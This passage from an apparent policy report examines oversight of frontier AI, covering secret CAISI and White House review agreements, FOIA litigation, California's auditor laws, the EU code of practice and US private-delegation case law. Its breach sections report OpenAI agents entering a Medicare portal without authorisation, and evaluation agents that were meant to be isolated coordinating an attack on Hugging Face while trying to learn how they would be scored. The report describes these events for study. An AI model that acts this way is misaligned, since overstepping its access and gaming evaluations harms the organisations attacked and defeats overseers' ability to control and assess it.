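2. The instrument could significantly affect American foreign policy, or the chair or senior minority member of one of Congress's two foreign affairs committees has asked about it in writing.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI are American companies, so CAISI's agreements with them fail the first condition. Google DeepMind's case is less clear because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and NIST did not specify which legal entity signed. If a British company signed, the agreement would still have to meet the second condition. Under the act, Congress could therefore have a stronger right to see a non-binding understanding with a small French developer than one with OpenAI.

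### What Congress has seen

No congressional committee is publicly known to have received the CAISI agreements or the classified benchmarks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the original memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites a spokesperson who mentioned "updated MOUs", but outsiders can't compare the two versions.

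Committees may have learned more in closed briefings, which often leave no public record. The intelligence committees have the best claim to see the benchmarks, because the law requires the executive to keep them informed of intelligence activities and the National Security Agency is helping to write the tests. The administration could reply that testing a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity. Other legislators were still asking basic questions in the autumn. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to officials about the industry's influence on the August framework.

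Congress did have some leverage. In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share information about software flaws and fix them, but it published only a two-page press release about the programme. GOLD EAGLE appeared to depend on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on September 30. In a sworn statement, Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer at the public-interest group Protect Democracy, reports that a White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, 2026). Congress could have refused to renew the law unless the administration disclosed the terms of participation.

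From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas if their committees' rules allow it or their members agree. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party caucus in the House also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. As an informal group, it has no subpoena power, so it will depend on its members' contacts in industry and government for information.

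### Two freedom of information requests

Protect Democracy requested the text of the August framework on August 7, 2026, six days after officials said they had finished it. The group's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also sought the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the framework, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE.

The four agencies that received the request were slow to respond. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff. The Office of Science and Technology Policy said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment, and asked the group to paste the text into an email. By September 1, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had acknowledged the request, according to El-Mallawany. Protect Democracy sued that day. Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave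 a declaration supporting the suit, which suggests that state legislators were also having trouble getting the information.

The government answered on October 30, 12 weeks after the request, by withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small site's summary of the official letter, describes 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

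- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government claimed exemptions for national security, for information that another statute protects, and for privileged communications.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the scheme's legal authority. It claimed that the draft was privileged.
- Emails and a letter, 28 records in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a covered model before release. The government said it had derived these names from confidential customer lists.

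The national security claim is hard to reconcile with officials' reported acknowledgment in August that the framework was unclassified, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy on other grounds, saying that the government would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone. The officials may have been wrong or meant only part of the document. The government may also have classified the framework later, which the rules allow after a request arrives, but only under stricter procedures.

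The Supreme Court limited claims of privilege in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), holding that an agency can't use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide the final rules it applies. Protect Democracy can argue that a completed framework is such a rule. The government can answer that a voluntary scheme isn't law, and that the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims as of early November.

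The government refused to release anything, but it had to list what it was withholding, which gave the public some information. The messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, a day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and more than a month before the framework was ready. They support Sam Altman's statement that officials approved that model's customers one at a time.

A second request was more successful. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called that arrangement a conflict of interest.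 In return, the Pentagon could brief the companies on military missions and threats.

The documents also include an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, the day of the company's disputed deal. This suggests, in answer to Tillipman's question, that OpenAI and the department at least partly changed an existing agreement instead of writing a new one. The amendment lets OpenAI engineers work alongside military staff, even in combat commands. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, which would probably help outsiders judge the limits that OpenAI has described in public.

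Two other documents showed the department asking OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. Both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term. Outsiders cannot check this without the full contract.

### The Medicare breach

Requests for records work only if somebody knows there is something to ask about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency in charge didn't notice. The agent, which lacked the safeguards public models usually have, was researching medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from documents the government later released.

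| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
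| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the country's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | About 100 |
| October 6 | OpenAI testifies before a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| November 23 | The government gives parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts | 157 |

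The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to June 18, which would put it 84 days before OpenAI's email. It was already June 19 in Australia, so the gap is 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

OpenAI was unaware of the breach for at least part of that time because its monitoring failed. It knew about the breach for at least the last 29 days and chose not to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and now believed it should report even partial information. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

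After the email arrived, the government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Officials rated the incident "low" in impact because they had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. On September 18, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short silence makes sense while staff repair a flaw, but here the two organisations with the most to explain were discussing when the public should hear about the incident.

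The committee questioned Kwon 48 days before the government tabled its own emails, so its members couldn't publicly compare his account with the emails. Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has little practical power to compel a witness who stays in California. The government released the documents after Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, requested them. Such requests are hard to ignore because the Senate can order ministers to produce documents.

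According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI had been trying before the hearing to devise its own standard for voluntary disclosure. It had since reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI could take longer again unless Australia adopts the mandatory reporting it is considering.

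### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face became public much faster, because the victim noticed it.

| Date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 7 |
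| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 44 |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | About 60 |

OpenAI, which ran the test, traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI gave these dates in its August technical report on the incident.

METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. To find this out, METR must have had access to many of the agents' messages and some record of their reasoning. Congressional committees have no routine right to such material,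 though they could try to subpoena it.

No American law gives a private evaluator a right to a developer's logs, so METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's consent. A less cooperative company could have published its own account and refused to let anyone check it. By contrast, after a serious aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand the flight recorders whether or not the airline wants an investigation.

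OpenAI told the Australian committee that after the attack on Hugging Face, it reviewed past training incidents and found the Medicare breach. The review has since led it to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide. Public knowledge of all these incidents began when Hugging Face, an unusually capable victim, detected the intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed it, OpenAI might never have done the review, and Australia might still not know about the breach.

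### Keeping secrets without keeping out oversight

Some of this secrecy protects people. A report that explains exactly how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a list of unrepaired software flaws would be even more dangerous. Confidentiality also encourages companies to be candid. Developers voluntarily provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weakened safeguards, and they would probably stop if rivals could obtain the test results with a FOIA request.

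Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept much of this argument. They think many safety details should stay confidential and that the public couldn't interpret some of them anyway. They conclude that independent experts should see the details on the public's behalf, as financial auditors do with company accounts. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the comparison with accounting is a good one.

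The need for candour justifies secrecy about test results and model details much better than secrecy about rules. Attackers gain little from knowing how many days before release a company must submit its model, or whether it can appeal. Hiding the rules can also reduce cooperation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies not invited to the August briefing might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published. According to El-Mallawany, the founding director of CAISI has also argued for public testing tools because he thinks trusted, independent standards are worth the risk of disclosure.

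#### Redacted texts

The White House could publish its seven-page framework with the capability thresholds blacked out. Readers would still learn what companies must submit, who decides and how a company can respond. FOIA already requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part, which is surprising for a framework based on a public executive order. A judge can read the pages in private and decide whether the government is right.

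#### Closed briefings

Legislators could see the trusted partner lists and the benchmark results in a closed session. This would let a committee check whether officials were favouring particular companies without exposing anyone's customers. But members couldn't openly use what they learned to persuade colleagues or voters, so a closed session works best when the law also requires a public summary.

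#### Cleared auditors

Auditors with security clearances could test whether the classified benchmarks measure what officials claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read a company's sensitive material on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

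The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already has staff with clearances, but it depends heavily on agencies to cooperate. The Washington Post reported that several agencies were refusing to cooperate fully with a GAO inquiry into the Department of Government Efficiency's access to sensitive data. GAO can sue for records, but a federal court dismissed its 2002 suit over Vice President Dick Cheney's meetings with energy companies, ruling that GAO lacked standing. Congress may therefore have to subpoena the records itself or withhold money until an agency cooperates.

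A legislature can also ask for a list before it asks for the documents. Since 2001, the Australian Senate has required government bodies to list their contracts worth at least A$100,000, and to state whether each contains confidentiality terms and why. Committees could use a similar list of AI testing agreements, memoranda and contracts to decide which documents to request, and the list would reveal no technical secrets.

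## Can a legislature delegate to private bodies and keep control?

Outside auditors could check much of what legislators and the public can't see, but a legislature that relies on them has to control the auditors as well as the developers. California passed the first American laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and the European Union let independent experts and industry bodies write much of the detail of its AI Act. The licensed overseers that Hadfield and Clark propose would have more power than California's auditors, so it is easier to see in their proposal where a legislature could lose control.

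### How licensed overseers would work

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. In outline, the scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a date by which every developer of frontier models must have hired a licensed overseer. It also states the result it wants, such as high confidence that nobody can get past a model's safeguards and use it to make certain toxins.
2. A group of experts at a licensing agency judges which testing companies can deliver that result, and licenses several of them.
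3. Each developer picks an overseer, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The developer can switch to another one later.
4. The overseer works out how to test the models and what the developer must fix. The government can authorise it to impose requirements and collect fines.
5. The agency audits the overseers. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The first step fails if the goal is too vague. In the example, the expert group decides what counts as "high confidence", so elected politicians would have decided little beyond the subject. Hadfield and Clark expect the requirements to become more exact as the agency learns. That is reasonable in a new field, but until then the experts would decide how much risk the public bears.

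Licensing several overseers doesn't help much if they have too few clients. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. Frontier AI has a few more than that, but if six developers divided evenly among three overseers, each overseer would have two clients and would be reluctant to offend either. The proposed remedies are competition law, caps on market share and rules that make it easy to switch overseers. None of them creates more developers, and the last also makes it easier for a developer to leave a strict overseer.

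The most familiar danger is that developers will choose the most lenient overseer. They may know which overseers are lenient long before the agency does, even though in theory every licence holder meets the same public standard and overseers compete only on cost and efficiency. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, developers and regulators as players in a game, notes that developers may move to regulators who favour them. Its results suggest that regulators stay reliable when the government rewards them for it or when they have a reputation to protect.

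Credit rating agencies had valuable reputations, but these didn't protect the public. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and many investments with top ratings later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded the agencies from liability for errors and that the government did not formally oversee them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies instead of letting banks choose them. The final law ordered a study first, and the system never took effect.

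Brundage and colleagues propose milder remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, standard terms of engagement would make shopping for auditors harder, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. Hadfield and Clark add that overseers would have a reason to expose a rival that cheats to win business. Having a public body assign auditors would probably do more to stop shopping than any of these measures, but it would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to improve testing.

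The last step fails if the agency can't judge the overseers. Hadfield and Clark argue that supervising five or ten overseers is easier than supervising, say, 1,000 companies. The argument is good when those companies are banks or employers that use AI, but poor when they are frontier developers, because there would be about as many overseers as developers. The agency would still need engineers who can tell a good test from a bad one, and a budget to pay them. Hadfield and Clark recognise this, and cite the poor funding of the officials who supervised Boeing's safety checks.

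Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The board inspects accounting firms and can fine them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. A similar body for AI would bring scarce experts together, but legislators would still depend on it to judge how good the auditors were.

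### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither act makes a developer hire an auditor, despite that headline.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 to register first with the Government Operations Agency, which is part of the governor's administration. Auditors must also describe their methods, keep their records for ten years and stay independent of their clients.

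SB 813 also lets the agency designate an auditor with proven expertise as an independent verification organization (IVO), an optional higher rank. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. The grounds the agency must consider for doing so include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

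Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that on September 18 Newsom ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. In the same order, he raised the idea of placing IVOs inside frontier developers. A group of experts was to advise him in November on whether to require this, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

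An auditor under these acts can choose its methods and judge whether a company's controls work, but it can't approve a model, order a change or stop a release. It gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to file a copy with the state. The agency may obtain information about an audit when it investigates alleged misconduct, but only after someone has reported it.

The definition of a covered audit is also narrow, including only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier models, that law is mainly the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so an auditor could find that a company follows its own safety framework perfectly without assessing whether the framework is good enough. The audits that six companies promised the White House in September may fall outside the acts if they don't check compliance with a California law.

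An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, published on EIN Presswire in June, announced that a state commission would write voluntary standards. Neither feature remained by September. California has thus adopted something like Hadfield and Clark's approved overseers without the public goals that would make private oversight democratic.

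### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In a manoeuvre common in Sacramento, Senator Jerry McNerney then replaced the text with a plan for AI. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's source.

The new text resembled a proposal by Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggested that developers could volunteer for oversight by a licensed private body, which would certify them and audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

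Ball mainly argues that American law treats other basic technologies this way. Victims of a telephone swindle, for example, can't sue the phone company. He also expects plaintiffs to sue the richest company in the chain instead of the most culpable one, and he doesn't want judges and juries without expertise to write the first safety standards case by case. But he notes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. A private certificate would have to be very demanding to make up for the missing regulation and the missing lawsuits.

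The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much of this plan survived:

| | First AI versions, 2025 | As signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | The attorney general, for three years at a time | The Government Operations Agency, with no fixed term |
| What the bodies do | Certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Assess risks and audit companies' controls |
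| What a developer gains in court | At first a defence against claims for injury or property damage, later a presumption that it took reasonable care | An audit that met an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| What the bodies tell the legislature each year | Among other things, whether existing tests and safeguards are adequate | Their standards and methods, and changes in their governance, funding or application details |

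Suppose somebody uses a certified model to disable a hospital's equipment, and an injured patient sues the developer. Under the first AI version of the bill, the certificate could have defeated the claim even if the developer had been careless. Under the next version, the patient would have had to rebut a presumption that the developer was careful. Under the enacted law, the court can weigh an audit with the other evidence. The legislature took the most important decision, whether the developer had been careful enough, away from private certifiers and left it to the courts.

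It also dropped the requirement that the private bodies tell legislators whether tests and safeguards are keeping up with the risks, which is probably what legislators most need to know.

### Fees and control in California

Bauer-Kahan herself told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. The acts allow these contracts but include rules meant to limit the harm. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work.

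The rules on changing jobs are weaker. An early version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. As enacted, it only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit, so somebody could give a developer a favourable audit and ask for a job there as soon as it ends. The act is stricter about people who move from a client to an auditor. The auditor can't assign them to check work they were responsible for at the client within the past year.

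Under either act, a developer that finds its first auditor too critical can hire a second. The records auditors must keep give some protection, because a plaintiff who suspects this might obtain the first report in a lawsuit.

The legislature has kept a fair amount of control over the auditors, but they have very little power. It can amend or repeal both acts, subject to the governor's veto, and it decides how the agency spends the registration fees. It will also receive a report from working groups that advise on the criteria for IVOs. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the industry will help decide who is fit to audit it. The legislature can't cancel a particular IVO's designation by itself, and cancelling one wouldn't stop a release.

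### The European code of practice

The EU let outsiders write the details of legally binding duties. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves much of the method to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead it. About 1,000 participants could comment on three drafts. The experts finished the code in July 2025, about two months after the act's deadline.

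Developers could also attend separate workshops with the experts. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. Civil society groups had far fewer opportunities to speak with the drafters. The Commission said the code was addressed mainly to developers, and it promised to give all participants minutes of the workshops.

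That is a good reason to ask developers whether a particular test is practical. It is a weaker reason to give them extra time to discuss which risks the code should cover, because they have a large stake in that question and no special right to answer it.

Parliament had little influence over the same question. In March 2025 the third draft of the code made it optional for developers to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The act gives Parliament no vote on the code, so members who had negotiated the act objected in a letter to the Commission. They called it undemocratic to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed. The Commission and representatives of the national governments assessed the final text together and found it adequate.

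The finished code names four risks that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights when they do, which leaves them more discretion over risks to those rights than over risks from weapons.

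OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the act, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, which is a modest burden.

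Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request restrictions or withdrawals, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. Even if a developer follows the code, the Commission can question it about a danger the code missed.

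So the EU has kept public control, but its executive, the Commission, holds most of it. Parliament can block some of the Commission's changes to the act's technical details, such as the computing power above which the act presumes a systemic risk. It can't veto the code, and it normally can't start revising the act until the Commission proposes a revision.

### Technical standards

Standards give companies stronger protection than the code. A developer that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the act the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. Their first AI standards mainly concern high-risk uses such as recruitment software, so they affect frontier developers less directly than the code does.

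Companies have a practical advantage because they can pay employees to sit on committees for years. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the main European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Hadfield and Clark don't think more open committees would solve the problem. When engineers wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about when recruitment software is unfair.

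Standards can also be hard to access. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that European standards must be freely available when EU law refers to them as a way of showing compliance.

Parliament has slightly more say over standards than over the code. It can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. Few members have the time or the engineering knowledge to use this power well.

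### What the US Constitution allows

If Congress wanted to create licensed overseers, it would have to satisfy the courts as well as the industry. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. Courts have let Congress delegate much of that power to agencies, but they are more suspicious of delegation to private parties.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 law let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages that would also bind smaller producers. Producers could formally stay out, but all of them owed a 15% tax, and only those who joined got nearly all of it back. The Supreme Court struck the law down, calling this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they regulated.

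Congress passed a new coal law, and the Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Producers could still propose minimum prices, but a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Under this test of subordination, a private body may help to exercise federal power if a public body supervises it and makes the real decision.

A long dispute over passenger trains showed how the test works when private and public bodies share power. A 2008 law required Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write punctuality standards jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration. The standards affected freight railways, whose tracks Amtrak uses. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could decide. A federal appeals court first struck the law down because it considered Amtrak private. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government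 for this purpose, so the Court didn't have to rule on private delegation.

The appeals court then also objected that Amtrak could use regulatory power against companies with competing interests. In 2018 it removed the arbitrator and allowed the standards to go ahead, because without one Amtrak could no longer impose a standard that the public agency opposed.

The most recent Supreme Court decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for people who would otherwise struggle to get them. A private non-profit company runs the fund and estimates each quarter how much money the fund needs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can revise the estimate before using it to set the rate companies pay. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves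 its budget, writes the rules it must apply and hears appeals from its decisions. The challengers complained that the FCC nearly always accepted the estimates, but the majority gave more weight to the FCC's power to reject them.

A court may strike down a delegation if the public body has too little power over the private one, as happened in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport, while the Federal Trade Commission could only check that the rules were consistent with the law. An appeals court found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Within weeks Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the revised law. Courts continued to disagree about whether the private authority could also enforce the rules, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of its FCC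 decision.

The rule in these cases applies to Congress but not to California's legislature, because the federal Constitution doesn't dictate how a state divides its own legislative power. States must still respect due process, which can prevent them from giving a self-interested company power over others. California's courts also apply their own limits on delegation.

### Applying the test

A pledge easily satisfies the limits on delegating to private bodies because it creates no public power for an agency to supervise. The six companies that signed the September accord received no power over anyone else. Each promised to do things with its own models that it was already free to do.

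A testing agreement passes for a similar reason. CAISI is a public body, and a developer that gives it a model still makes a decision that was already the developer's to make. The answer might change if a statute required CAISI to accept a private tester's verdict, or let one developer set the pass mark for its competitors.

The licensed overseers that Hadfield and Clark describe are much harder to fit within these cases. Developers would have to hire one, and it could impose requirements and collect fines. In the coal, railway and telecommunications cases, a public body could reject a particular decision. The state could revoke an overseer's licence, but that power alone may not be enough, because it is so drastic that an agency would rarely use it, and a developer fined unfairly needs someone who can cancel the fine.

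The safest design would let the agency change an overseer's rules and let developers appeal to the agency. But an overseer might then need official approval before changing a test, which would slow the private innovation that is the main reason for having overseers. The agency would also need enough expertise to review individual decisions. As a compromise, new tests could take effect at once while the agency kept the right to cancel them. The horse-racing cases suggest that courts might accept this compromise more readily for rules than for penalties.

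Unlike the coal producers, Hadfield and Clark's overseers wouldn't compete with the companies they regulate, and a developer that disliked its overseer could choose another. A court might therefore see less danger of private parties using public power against their rivals.

Ball's voluntary scheme raises a different problem, because a private certificate would take away the right to sue from injured third parties who never agreed to the scheme. Ball would give a public commission the power to audit the private bodies and revoke their licences. Whether that would satisfy a court is uncertain, but legislatures have wide power to change liability rules themselves. An IVO in California has no comparable effect on anyone's rights, since developers can ignore it and courts can disagree with it.

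### Influence without legal power

The test of subordination applies only when a private party receives legal power, but companies can shape outcomes without it. For example, under the executive order of June 2026, the developer and the government choose "trusted partners" for early access to a model. A water company they leave out may be more exposed to attack. But it would probably have nothing to challenge in court, because it has lost no legal right and the developer was always free to decide who could use its model first.

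Audits can work similarly. An auditor's favourable report might persuade a bank to buy a model, an insurer to cover its developer or a jury to believe that the developer was careful. If most developers then adopt the same auditor's methods, those methods become the industry's safety standard even though no public body has approved them. The same could happen with the internal standards that signatories of the September accord agreed to write.

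The constitutional cases also mainly protect people from too much private power. The coal, freight and telecommunications challenges all involved unwanted burdens. AI auditors are more likely to be too lenient than too strict, and a developer has no reason to challenge leniency. The people at risk would usually struggle to sue, because a federal court requires a concrete injury traceable to the defendant, and a slightly higher chance of a future disaster is hard to present as such an injury.

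## Can legislatures take the decisions back?

In 2020, after two crashes had killed 346 people, Congress took back some of the authority over aircraft safety that Boeing employees had exercised on the government's behalf. As with AI, legislators were trying to regain control of technical decisions from a company that understood its product better than the regulator did.

### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

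The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before American airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to check every part, so the law lets it appoint employees of the manufacturer to do some of the checking. The FAA used to select these employees individually, and they reported directly to it. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the agency authorises a company to choose and supervise its own certifiers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

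The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification work independently. In September 2020, the House transportation committee's final report documented cases in which Boeing's certifiers knew of safety problems and did not tell the agency. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the certifiers who answered had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

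Congress was partly responsible. Less than four weeks before the first crash, a new law had required the FAA to hand over more of the work, as manufacturers wanted.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegated certification but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each certifier that a company chooses, and managers who interfere with certifiers face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions about critical design features.

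Later reviews were mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against certifiers, but could still do so through pay and layoffs. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. That January, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. This was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence about the new rules on design, but the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing.

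The FAA did have the power to respond without Boeing's consent. It limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month, just as it had earlier grounded the MAX for 20 months.

The FAA could take decisions back because Congress had made certification a public decision. No American agency has a comparable general power over AI. A developer needs no federal certificate to release a model, so Congress would have to create the power before anyone could delegate or reclaim it. The FAA also has detailed standards. For example, it requires that a failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a model escaping its developer's control. An agency also can't recall model weights that strangers have already copied, so it would have no equivalent to grounding aircraft.

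The staffing problem does apply to AI. A statute can give an agency the final decision, but if the agency has 45 people to oversee 1,500, it will approve a lot of work it hasn't really checked.

### What three states have made compulsory

California, New York and Illinois have turned several of the developers' voluntary pledges into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, as companies promised in Seoul, and report on each new model, as they promised the White House in 2023. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights. A company that does not follow its framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

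Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must give the legislature an anonymised summary every year.

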